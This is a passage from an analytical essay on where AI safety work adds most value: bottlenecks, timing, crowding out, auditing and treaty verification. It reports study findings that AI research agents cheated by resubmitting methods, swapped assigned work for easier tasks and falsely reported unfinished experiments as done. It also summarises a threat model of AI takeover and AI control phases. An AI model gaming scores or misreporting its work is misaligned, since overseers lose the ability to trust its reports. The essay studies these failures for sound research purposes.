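A rule and the means to measure compliance also depend on each other. A regulator can do little to enforce a rule if it can't tell whether a company has broken it, and a company can ignore an unwelcome measurement if no rule requires it to act. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviewed papers that try to connect AI safety and AI ethics, and found that 13 of 38 safety papers but only 1 of 21 ethics papers included the theme that public oversight needs both knowledge and enforceable authority.

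The general pattern has exceptions. Deflecting asteroids and storing food require different skills, but they are substitutes because each can prevent extinction if the other fails. The same is true of training an AI model to behave well and containing it in case the training fails. The three companies protecting copies of one model do the same kind of work, but their efforts are complements. Similar work can also be complementary when success is still very unlikely, as on the rising part of the logistic curve.

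Work that complements other people's efforts can become redundant once others have done enough of it. Suppose a regulator acts on a reported flaw only if three independent teams confirm it. If there is one other team, an extra team achieves nothing, because there will be only two confirmations. If there are two others, the extra team makes the difference, and if there are fifty, it is unnecessary. An estimate based on the first two cases would suggest that having more teams always makes an extra one more valuable, while an estimate based on the last two would suggest that it always makes an extra one less valuable.

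Other people's work can also go so far that one's own is no longer needed. A rule requiring safeguards on a risky type of model makes research on those safeguards more valuable. But if the government goes further and bans the models, and everyone complies, there are no such models left to safeguard.

### Finding the bottleneck

To judge whether others' effort would make a contribution more or less valuable in a particular world, one can look for the bottleneck that would remain there after others had done their part. This means listing what success would require, estimating how well each requirement would be met without the contribution, and identifying the one that would still limit overall success. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* tries to explain differences in income between countries by applying similar reasoning to whole economies, where a problem at any point in a production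 chain can reduce output.

Suppose successful auditing needs a good method for finding flaws, enough trained inspectors and a way to repair what they find. The table gives an invented probability that each part will be good enough without extra work. It also shows how much one more project on a given part would raise the chance that all three are good enough, assuming the project closes 5 per cent of the gap between that part's probability and 100 per cent.

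| Part | Probability without coordination | Probability with coordination | Gain from a project without coordination | Gain from a project with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0021 | 0.0006 |
| Training inspectors | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0021 | 0.0036 |
| Repairing flaws | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0036 | 0.0216 |

In the coordinated world, others have nearly finished the method for finding flaws, so a project on it is worth less than a third as much as it would be without coordination. A repair project is worth six times as much as it would be without coordination, because the rest of the system is ready and repair is holding it back. Training inspectors also becomes more valuable, even though others are training more of them, because the better method for finding flaws more than makes up for the extra competition.

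These gains still need to be weighted by how likely each world is and how likely the work is to be used there. In the worked example, about half the value of a project on finding flaws comes from the coordinated world, compared with 95 per cent for a repair project. A team that described both as "auditing work" would miss this difference.

The most obvious bottleneck isn't always the best one to work on. If nobody knows how to repair the flaws, a year of work might close far less than 5 per cent of the gap. A different problem can also become the bottleneck before a project is finished, especially if the original one is as obvious to others as the need for better containment was after the 2026 incidents.

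For backup safeguards, one should instead ask which dangers would get past all the safeguards that others had built, and whether the contribution would stop any of them. The question is different because a weak backup doesn't limit how much a strong one helps. Suppose one safeguard fails 90 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. Lowering the weaker safeguard's failure rate by one percentage point reduces the risk that both fail by 0.3 points, while the same improvement to the stronger one reduces it by 0.9 points.

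## What early work can supply that a later surge of effort cannot

Predicting the bottleneck in a future world also means predicting when other people will start work. Suppose a law requiring audits passes in 2030, and the regulator must choose its auditing methods by the end of 2032. Companies may need a year to hire people, and those people may need another year to learn the subject. Much of their work will then come too late to inform the regulator's choice, so it won't count towards others' effort.

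In the worked example, others supply 900 researcher-years in the coordinated world. If 600 of those come too late, only 300 count. With logarithmic returns, this triples the value there of an extra year that comes in time, and raises the coordinated world's share of the expected value from 28 to 53 per cent.

### Ord's reasons for working early or late

Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of labour gives one main reason to work late and four to work early. The reason to work late is near-sightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. Early work therefore often goes to the wrong problem. Ord thought early research on a specific risk could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. An overview on the EA Forum, *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, instead treats near-sightedness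 as a reason to work on dangers that are close.

An expected surge of effort strengthens the case for waiting, because people who start after a law passes can read what it requires, while a team working today has to guess what it will require. But Ord's tenfold discount already includes the chance that others would have done the work anyway, so also dividing by others' effort would count that effort twice.

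His reasons to work early fare differently when a surge is likely:

- Course setting means finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction and changing it. This becomes more valuable, because there will be more effort to steer. If better priorities make 2,000 later researcher-years 5 per cent more useful, that is worth 100 researcher-years. The newcomers have to be free to follow the advice, however, and a law may already have fixed their tasks.
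- Self-improvement means gaining lasting skills or making an organisation run better. Ten people who double their productivity still do the work of only 20, which adds little to a surge of 1,000. It matters much more if each of them will train 50 newcomers.
- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for example by recruiting. Ord suggests that one early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred later hours. With logarithmic returns, those hundred hours are worth no more than one hour today if the field has grown a hundredfold in the meantime. Growth therefore loses most of its advantage in worlds with a surge and keeps it in worlds without one.
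- Serial depth means that some work consists of stages that people must complete in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. This is the clearest case of something that a late surge can't supply.

Ord also allows for some early research on specific risks. It can show whether a risk is credible, and it can help to cause the later surge by giving a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers.

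### A task with five stages

Suppose building a system to check compliance with an AI treaty takes five one-year stages, and each can start only after the previous one ends. The system must be ready in six years. A surge of 1,000 people will arrive two years before the deadline, but a team of ten could start sooner.

| Who works on the system | Researcher-years | Stages complete at the deadline |
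|---|---|---|
| The surge alone | 2,000 | 2 |
| Ten people starting in two years, then the surge | 2,020 | 4 |
| Ten people starting in one year, then the surge | 2,030 | 5 |
| Ten people starting now, without the surge | 50 | 5 |

When the surge is coming, 30 early researcher-years determine whether the system is ready, although they are only about 1.5 per cent of the total. The team can wait one year without harm, but not two.

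All this assumes that extra people can't shorten a stage. If 1,000 people could complete each stage in under five months, no one would need to start early. Stages are hardest to shorten when they involve waiting, as in a year-long trial of monitoring equipment or building trust between governments. Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any other factor on his list. The examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit of starting early compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

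Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a late surge of money. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. In their model, funders choose how much to spend each year on research and on influence over AI development, and the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as these accumulate. Some versions include a "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI arrives when funders know it is coming and can spend much of what they have left. A six-month alarm improved the outcome by 36 per cent, but it also made it best to spend at a higher rate in the years before the alarm. This may be because late money does most good when earlier work has already brought the chance of success up to the steep part of the curve.

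The late money in this model comes from the same funders as the early money, and they can plan for it. Cook and Corlouer list the model's poor handling of other people's research as a critical limitation, so the result is only weak evidence about a surge of effort from other people.

### How quickly researchers change subject

A surge also takes time because most of the people in it have to leave other work. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. He studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside money for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He measured how similar each topic was to scientists' earlier publications, and used their decisions about whether to apply to infer how they weighed the money against the trouble of switching.

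Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, explains that a typical competition offered $2 million to $3 million. Scientists would have to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30 per cent, a common amount in his data. That is more than any of the NIH's usual grants provide. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints the abstract of an earlier draft, which estimates that a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change of subject, would cost an extra $1 million a year, a fourfold increase in funds.

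Similarity to their past work affected scientists' decisions to apply far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th percentile. If safety work follows the same pattern, a surge of effort will mostly go to subjects similar to what people already work on. Security work could grow quickly, as it did in 2026, but few people have a background close to treaty verification.

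Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers and wrote papers closer to the competition's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a short burst of money may not keep people in a subject for long.

Redirecting scientists may still be worthwhile despite these results. Myers found that the extra cost may be more than offset because targeted grants attracted more productive applicants. An AI law also differs considerably from an NIH competition. A law can create permanent jobs, and AI researchers don't have to re-equip a laboratory when they change topic. An emergency may also lead researchers to change topic when money wouldn't.

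The COVID-19 vaccines show how fast a surge of effort can work when the slow stages are already complete. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Moderna began testing a vaccine in people that March. By then, researchers had spent decades learning to use mRNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells. Others, studying the related coronavirus that causes MERS, had worked out how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Governments then spent large sums on trials and factories. But people picked out this success afterwards, and much of the early mRNA research had other aims, such as treating cancer. A funder in 2010 would have struggled to tell which vaccine research a future pandemic would need.

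### AI systems as the surge

AI systems may supply much of the later effort, and they do not need a $4 million grant to change research topics. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested how well AI agents do one kind of safety research, correcting familiar faults in AI models. It covered ten faults, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time. Each searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

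The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each one, their best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. They brought its alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

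For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, while they paid the humans $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding training hardware.

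Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. A monitor detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score, and none of these became a reported result. The study covered only faults that existing tests can measure, and it didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

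The agents also depended on earlier human work. When they optimised for a single test, their methods didn't carry over to new tests, so they needed the several different tests that people had built for each fault. Without their literature survey, they closed 20.7 per cent of the gap instead of 29.4 per cent, though this compares only one run with the survey and one without.

### What AI agents still get wrong

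AI agents do much worse when they cannot test whether they are right. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, and those researchers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and they finished with more than half of the money unspent.

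Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, with a different model and different software, produced nearly all the same failures.

Later tests suggest that newer models share some of these weaknesses. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) analysed 168 attempts at physics research by GPT-6 Astra and found that most failures didn't come from mistakes in physics. Agents often missed the key literature, or checked a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result itself. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined the records of 64 attempts at open scientific problems and found agents replacing the assigned work with something easier. One agent wrote a program to confirm that it had finished its experiments, but based the program on an incomplete list, so it reported success with four experiments missing.

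*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) helps explain the contrast with Anthropic's study. Software agents overlooked their own errors 76 per cent of the time but still completed 72 per cent of their tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. Agents doing science mostly lacked such checks, and they neither noticed nor fixed their mistakes.

Using more AI agents may not make up for this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews evidence that teams of agents did worse than their best member and that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. A thousand copies of one model may therefore add much less than a thousand researchers would.

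In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry most about tasks where human judgement is also unreliable. One such task is deciding whether a good score on an honesty test means that a much more capable system will be honest in use. Another is combining hundreds of results into one estimate of risk, when many of those results may share a hidden flaw because the same model produced them. If agents learn from human approval, their remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, base this on argument rather than measurement, and they think it holds even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

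### Which early work keeps its value

The work most likely to become redundant is work that AI agents can check for themselves, which includes training away faults that good tests already measure, writing research code and running short experiments. If AI systems add the equivalent of 10,000 researcher-years of such work to each world in the worked example, the value of an extra human year falls by 97 per cent under logarithmic returns. The correlation between conditions and others' effort also almost disappears, because the totals are now 10,900 and 10,100 instead of 900 and 100. The coordinated world's share of the remaining value rises from 28 to 76 per cent, because the totals are nearly equal and the work is more likely to be used there.

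Work that gives agents a target, or helps people judge whether to trust the results, becomes more useful as AI labour gets cheaper. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when nobody has built a test for a fault. Someone who discovers a new kind of fault and builds several independent tests for it could put thousands of agents to work on it. Methods for checking AI-written research, and training people to judge it, gain value in the same way. Early work keeps this advantage only if the agents still have these weaknesses when the surge arrives. A team that spends five years on something agents learn to do after three will have wasted much of its effort.

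AI labour also changes how early people have to start. Suppose agents cut three of the treaty system's five stages to a month each, but testing the equipment and training inspectors still take a year each. A surge that begins two years before the deadline would finish three months late. The early team would need a head start of three months instead of three years, provided it knew when the surge would come.

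## How others react to a contribution, and what follows if everyone reasons alike

If the early team announces that it has begun work on the system for checking a treaty, a government laboratory that had planned a similar project may cancel it, or may join in because someone has started on the slow first stage. The calculation so far leaves out both responses because it treats others' effort as fixed within each world.

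Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the share of each added unit of work that others withdraw. One extra researcher-year then raises total effort by only 1 − ρ years, and the expected value becomes

V = p₁c₁(1 − ρ₁)m₁ + p₂c₂(1 − ρ₂)m₂ + …

If ρ is 0, nobody reacts. If it is 1, others withdraw a full year for every year added, and total effort stays the same. Crowding in makes ρ negative. At −0.2, for example, every ten years of work attract two more from other people.

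The formula treats a year of one's own work and a year of other people's as interchangeable. If they aren't, the loss when others do less depends on what they were doing. For example, if a new team that looks for flaws hires people away from teams that repair them, and repair is the bottleneck, the extra flaws found may be worth less than the repairs that no longer get done.

This discount is separate from the correlation term. If others withdraw half a year of work for every year added in both worlds of the worked example, the contribution loses half its value, but the coordinated world's share stays at 28 per cent. Multiplying the averages still gives a result 2.35 times too high. The shares change only when ρ differs between the worlds.

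| ρ with coordination | ρ without coordination | Expected value | Coordinated world's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00097 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00048 | 28% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.00077 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.00044 | 60% |

A difference in either direction is plausible. If a law requires each company to pay for a fixed number of audits, free audits by an outside team wouldn't let it cut back, whereas a company that audits voluntarily can stop whenever someone else does the work. But a government that wants fifty auditing teams may fund one fewer if an extra team already exists.

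What people do with the effort they withdraw also matters. Researchers who move to another safety problem of equal value do not reduce the value of safety work overall. A company that spends the money it saves on making its models more capable may do harm that the formula leaves out.

### The theory of privately supplied public goods

Economists developed the theory of such reactions by studying charitable giving. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, modelled people who divide their income between private spending and a single public good. They care about the total supply of the good, not who pays for it. Warr proved that redistributing income among contributors does not change the total supply, however much their tastes differ, as long as nobody loses more than they were contributing.

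In the model, contributors give until another dollar of the public good is worth as much to them as another dollar of private spending. At given prices, each contributor's private spending therefore depends only on the total supply of the public good. Adding up their budgets shows that this total depends on their combined income, however it is divided among them. If $10 moves from one contributor to another, the first gives $10 less and the second gives $10 more.

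For example, suppose two donors have $60 each, and each gives until their private spending equals the total supply of the public good. Each keeps $40 and gives $20, so the total is $40. If $10 moves from one to the other, they give $10 and $30, and the total is still $40. But if $30 moves, the poorer donor has $30 and stops giving, while the richer one gives $45, so the total rises to $45. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, generalised Warr's result and showed that large redistributions can change the total by changing who contributes. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, add that neutrality also fails if the redistribution involves people who weren't contributing.

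A gift from outside can therefore still increase the public good, despite the neutrality result. If an outsider adds $10 to the public good, the two donors respond as though their combined income had risen by $10, and they spend some of the gain on themselves. The total rises from $40 to $43.33, so ρ is two-thirds. If a government instead taxes each donor $5 and spends the $10 on the public good, the total stays at $40 and ρ is 1.

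The offset for outside money gets closer to complete as the number of donors grows. With a hundred donors of this kind, ρ is about 0.99. But safety funders can choose among many public goods, and Warr's proof doesn't extend directly to more than one.

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's theorem in the laboratory by unexpectedly redistributing income within groups of players. As the theorem predicts, the groups' total contributions didn't change, but individual players adjusted their contributions by less than predicted.

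### Why crowding out is usually partial

Real donors don't behave like the donors in Warr's model. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that if people cared only about the total given, the share of the population that gives would shrink towards zero as the population grew. He concluded that the model fails to explain even the broadest facts about charity.

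*Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) proposes instead that people give partly because of social pressure, guilt, sympathy or the "warm glow" of having given. Someone else's gift doesn't provide the warm glow, so donors reduce their own gifts by less than others add. Safety researchers may have similar motives. Someone who wants to solve a problem personally, or has built a career on it, may keep working on it after a rival team appears.

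Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, in *Why Do People Give?*, measured crowding out in an experiment where others gave either a little or a lot. Crowding out was weaker when others gave more, as impure altruism predicts, although they found little warm glow. If safety funders react the same way, ρ will be lower in the crowded world, which would raise the coordinated world's share of the expected value.

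### Evidence from charities

Crowding out is hard to measure because the same event can raise both grants and donations. After a hurricane, both the government and private donors give more to relief charities, so grants may appear to attract donations even if they displace some. In a 1998 study of US charities, Abigail Payne found no crowding out when she compared grants with donations directly. She then looked only at changes in grants that followed from a state's overall spending on transfers to individuals, which is less likely to reflect how donors feel about a particular charity. By that estimate, each extra dollar of grants displaced about 50 cents of donations. The same bias is likely to hide crowding out if public and private money for AI safety rise together after an incident.

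Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, applied similar methods to the tax returns of 8,062 US charities from 1985 to 2002. A $1,000 government grant reduced private donations by $727, for a ρ of about 0.73. The fall came from reduced fundraising. Charities that received a grant spent $137 less on fundraising and lost $772 in donations as a result, while donors responded directly to the grant by giving $45 more.

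Results from other countries range from complete crowding out to crowding in. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, reports that crowding out was close to 100 per cent among more than 13,000 Canadian charities, again largely because they did less fundraising. He also describes a study of more than 5,000 applications for UK lottery grants. A panel scored each project before choosing the winners, so the researchers could compare later changes in income between charities that won a grant and those with similar scores that didn't. The grants didn't fully displace other income and seem to have attracted more of it, especially for charities with incomes below £1 million a year.

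Andreoni suggests two reasons for crowding in. Winning a grant can show other donors that a charity is good, and a large early gift can make them confident that a project with high fixed costs will go ahead. Both could apply to a small safety organisation that few funders know. An established one may be more like the US charities. If it stops approaching other donors after receiving a grant, its funder could require it to match part of the grant with new donations, as Andreoni and Payne suggest.

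If ρ were 0.73 in both worlds, the contribution in the worked example would be worth 0.00026 instead of 0.00097. But these studies measured donations to charities, and researchers deciding how to spend their time may respond differently. AI companies also have motives that donors lack.

### Commercial incentives and risk awareness

The EA Forum post predicting that outside work will displace AI companies' own safety spending describes two equilibria. In the first, a company pays for safety work that protects its brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, until another dollar spent on that work would bring in no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. Suppose a company reaches that point at $100 million. If outsiders do $20 million of the same work, the company spends $80 million and the total doesn't change. The total rises only if outsiders supply more than $100 million, because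 the company then has nothing left to cut.

This could affect much of the field, since AI companies and non-profits do an increasing share of safety research, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* observes. The post adds that outside work of this kind can be slightly harmful, because companies will probably spend most of the savings developing AI faster. Published work saves money for every company that uses it.

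But the offset is complete only if outsiders supply what the company would otherwise buy. Suppose they instead build a tool that doubles what each dollar of safety spending achieves. If the commercial benefit of safety grows logarithmically, the tool adds the same amount to that benefit at every level of spending, so the value of the next dollar doesn't change. The company still spends $100 million and gets twice as much safety for it.

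Competition may reduce this gain. quevivasbien, in *Safety and performance with competing managers*, models two AI developers who can each cause a disaster that harms both. Each developer's safety benefits the other, so both have a reason to free-ride and end up less safe than they would like. When safety becomes cheaper, they buy more of it, but they also spend more on performance.

The post on equilibria also describes exceptions. According to the post, work on catastrophic risks is less likely to displace company spending when it does little to protect commercial interests. Staff who care about such risks may also do better work than the people a company would otherwise hire, for example by refusing to settle for a model that only looks safe. And some companies may pay for safety work that has no commercial benefit.

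The second equilibrium extends the post's argument about warning signs from governments to companies and the public. Warning signs lead to more safety work, which prevents further signs, so awareness of the risk declines and people do less of this work. On this view, even work that no company would have done can have little lasting effect if it makes failures less visible. Effort settles at a level that seems adequate given the warning signs, but that level may be far too low if AI systems are hiding their faults.

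The post divides AI development into three phases to decide when preventing warning signs is worthwhile. In the first, AI systems couldn't take over the world even without AI control (measures such as monitoring that stop a system from doing damage even if it tries). In the second, only AI control prevents a takeover. In the third, AI systems could take over even with AI control, so safety depends on whether they share human goals or accept correction.

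According to the post, control measures would ideally be inactive during the first phase, so that failures become visible, and working by the second. The post describes control research as useful if researchers keep it secret until then, but leaves open whether publishing it would be good. It recommends funding treaty verification research and policy advocacy, because advocates could turn a large warning sign into effective policy. AI companies would probably respond with more lobbying, but this would at least cost them money and, according to the post, probably wouldn't cancel out the advocates' work completely.

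### The cost of leaving incidents unprevented

The most serious objection is that the incidents would harm people. A funder who picks treaty verification over containment is choosing between two useful projects, but a team that withholds a working control method leaves people exposed to harm it could have prevented. If the public found out, the team would also lose the trust it needs when asking governments to act on its warnings.

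Withholding protection also requires knowing which phase the world is in. The post leaves open when the second phase will begin, and says it could be soon. Suppose that withholding a control method raises the chance of a visible incident by 10 percentage points, such an incident raises the chance of a treaty by 5 points, and a treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe by 20 points. Withholding the method then lowers that risk by 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that withholding it raises the risk by one point if the second phase has already begun. A chance of about 9 per cent that it has begun is then enough to cancel the expected gain, before counting any damage from the incident. These numbers are invented, but the gain depends on three uncertain steps, while a single mistake about the phase is enough to raise the risk.

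Control measures also take time to get right. OpenAI found flaws in its containment by having AI agents attack it. A company that waits until the second phase would have to find such flaws when failure could be catastrophic. The post acknowledges uncertainty about how long the measures take to put in place.

The events of 2026 support only half of the thermostat argument, that companies and governments do more after warning signs. Companies increased their security work after the Hugging Face break-in, and thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes a congressman who cited the incident when introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. These events don't show that companies and governments do less when warning signs stop, which is the half that would make prevention futile. Anthropic's staff move in April shows that a company can increase its safety work before a public incident.

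A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend and doesn't require anyone to hope for incidents. On this version, funders should expect a high ρ for work that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to do themselves, and a lower ρ for work such as treaty verification.

### Dividing work between worlds

Reactions become more complicated when many people use the same calculation. If everyone avoids the crowded world, they will soon crowd the other one.

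The contribution in the worked example was a single researcher-year that could be useful in either world. Some work can be aimed at one world, such as equipment for checking a treaty or safety tools for companies that face no regulation. With logarithmic returns, an extra year aimed at a world is worth

probability × chance of use ÷ total effort

where total effort includes everyone's work for that world. If this figure is higher in one world, moving a year of work there from the other does more good. People who share the same goal should therefore add work where the figure is highest until it is equal in both.

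An additional researcher-year is initially worth 0.24 ÷ 900, or about 0.00027, in the coordinated world and 0.07 ÷ 100, or 0.0007, in the uncoordinated one. The first 162.5 additional researcher-years should therefore go to the uncoordinated world. This brings total effort there to 262.5 researcher-years, at which point another one is worth 0.07 ÷ 262.5, also about 0.00027. After that, further work should be split in proportion to 0.24 and 0.07, with about 77 per cent going to the coordinated world and 23 per cent to the uncoordinated one.

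| Additional work (researcher-years) | For the uncoordinated world | For the coordinated world |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 162.5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| 500 | 239 | 261 |
| 2,000 | 577 | 1,423 |

The order can change if returns diminish more slowly. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first 276 researcher-years should go to the coordinated world. If efforts are complements, adding work to a world can make the next researcher-year there more valuable, so concentrating on one world may be better than balancing the two.

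Once the two worlds are in balance, a high ρ barely reduces the value of a contribution. Suppose someone adds a year to the uncoordinated world, and other funders move money to restore the balance. They withdraw 0.77 years from that world, so ρ is 0.77 there, but they add the same amount to the coordinated world, where it does just as much good.

### When everyone makes the same choice

People can restore the balance only if they know what others are doing. Suppose 500 researchers, each with one year to spend, see from the same figures that a year of work is worth 2.6 times as much in the uncoordinated world as in the coordinated one. If they all choose the uncoordinated world, total effort there rises from 100 to 600 researcher-years. The value of another year there drops to 0.00012, less than half the value of a year in the coordinated world. The group achieves about 14 per cent less than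 it would by dividing its work as in the table. With 2,000 researchers, the loss is about 41 per cent.

Each researcher may still have made a sensible choice. A researcher who sees a 50 per cent chance that all the others will choose the uncoordinated world, and a 50 per cent chance that none will, would expect a year there to be worth 0.00041, compared with 0.00027 in the coordinated world. They would have to be about 74 per cent sure that all the others were choosing the uncoordinated world before they chose the coordinated one. If all 500 researchers are less sure than that, they will all choose the uncoordinated world.

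People can also make the opposite mistake. If each person expects others to notice the neglected world and work on it, possibly no one will. Or everyone may respond to how many people worked on each world last year, all shifting from the coordinated world to the uncoordinated one and then back.

Poor information can push ρ above 1, so that adding work reduces the total. Barbieri and Malueg modelled contributors with private information and found that crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. In the auditing case, two teams might each hear of a newcomer and withdraw, assuming that the other will stay, which would leave one team fewer than before.

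If the 500 researchers know how many of them there are but can't communicate, each could choose at random, with a 48 per cent chance of picking the uncoordinated world. On average about 239 would pick it, and the actual number would usually be within about 20 of that. Differences in skill also help, because a hardware engineer and a policy analyst won't make the same choice even if they read the same figures. A public register of planned projects would let later researchers respond to earlier choices, provided people kept it up to date and removed abandoned plans.

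## Safety work that needs regulation or an international slowdown

A register of planned projects would tell researchers what others intend to do, but they would still have to judge whether anyone will use the results. The chance of use differs greatly between auditing methods for companies legally required to undergo audits, equipment for checking compliance with an international agreement, alignment research that needs years of slower AI development, and cheap safety measures for a company that cares little about safety.

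The calculation in each case depends on how likely it is that the condition that would make the work valuable will hold, how likely the work is to be used if it does, who else would do the work, whether their effort would be a substitute or a complement, and how much lead time the work needs. Any probability or number of researcher-years below without a source is illustrative.

### Auditing methods under law

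Some of the regulation that would make auditing methods useful already exists. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the company. Two California bills concern who would do this kind of work. As introduced, SB 813 had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 created a state register of AI auditors.

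One state's law can affect safety practices far beyond that state, because a developer may find it easier to follow the same practices everywhere. But Congress could override state laws, and legislators could weaken them before the first audit. Suppose there is an 85 per cent chance that the largest developers will have to submit to outside audits in 2029.

The use of a new safety method is less certain than the regulation it depends on. A law that only requires auditors to check whether a company followed its own written safety policy creates little demand for methods that find hidden dangers, because auditors can do this without testing any models. It also matters which auditors the state registers or designates, since a new method may reach companies only through them. The chance of use might therefore be 30 per cent with a legal duty and 10 per cent without one.

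Several organisations are already building the capacity to audit AI companies and their models. METR, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute examine companies' models or safeguards, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute works on outside checks of the companies. Demand for auditors may also come from trade policy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists accredited third-party auditors among those who could check that exported AI chips stay where they should. This demand could bring more people into the profession or draw existing auditors away from testing models.

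Suppose others supply 400 researcher-years by 2029 if the legal duty exists and 150 if it doesn't. With logarithmic returns, an extra researcher-year is worth 0.00074, and 86 per cent of that value comes from the case where the duty exists. Multiplying the average chance of use by the average marginal value ignores the correlation between them and gives 0.00084, which is 14 per cent too high. The same shortcut more than doubled the value in the worked example, but the correlation matters less here because the legal duty is so likely.

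The team should therefore concentrate on what will be scarce once audits are compulsory. A common standard for what an audit must contain would complement the work of METR and others by letting a regulator compare different auditors' findings, whereas another general method for finding flaws would compete with the methods they already use. A way of testing the auditors would also complement their work, because if companies choose and pay their auditors, each auditor has a reason to be lenient, and the problem grows as more auditors compete for business.

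The first Illinois audits are little more than a year away. A method that takes three years to develop will miss them, but auditors can still use it in 2030 and every year after. A standard is more urgent, because companies and auditors will form habits during the first round and may resist changing them.

### Means of verifying an international agreement

An agreement to limit AI development would have to include at least the United States and China. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes such an agreement, called Plan A. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, the team that wrote the scenario puts the probability of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. The team advocates the plan, so its estimate is unlikely to be too low. The verification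 calculations below use 10 per cent.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors must check that each country uses its declared computing power as it claims, and that it has no large undeclared stock of AI chips. The report describes six approaches, or layers:

- Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do.
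- Network taps could intercept the data that passes between chips.
- Sensors could measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
- Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- National intelligence agencies could look for violations by their usual means.

Any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance without the others, so the layers are backups for each other. Within a layer, however, most parts are necessary. For example, a network tap is of little use without secure computers that both sides trust to analyse what it records. A project that supplies the missing part of a design therefore complements other people's work on that design, while work on a rival design substitutes for it.

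The layers also differ in how ready they are. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, although it is unclear how well these programmes would work against a state whose officials stay loyal. They expect states could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until substantial research has been done on securing them.

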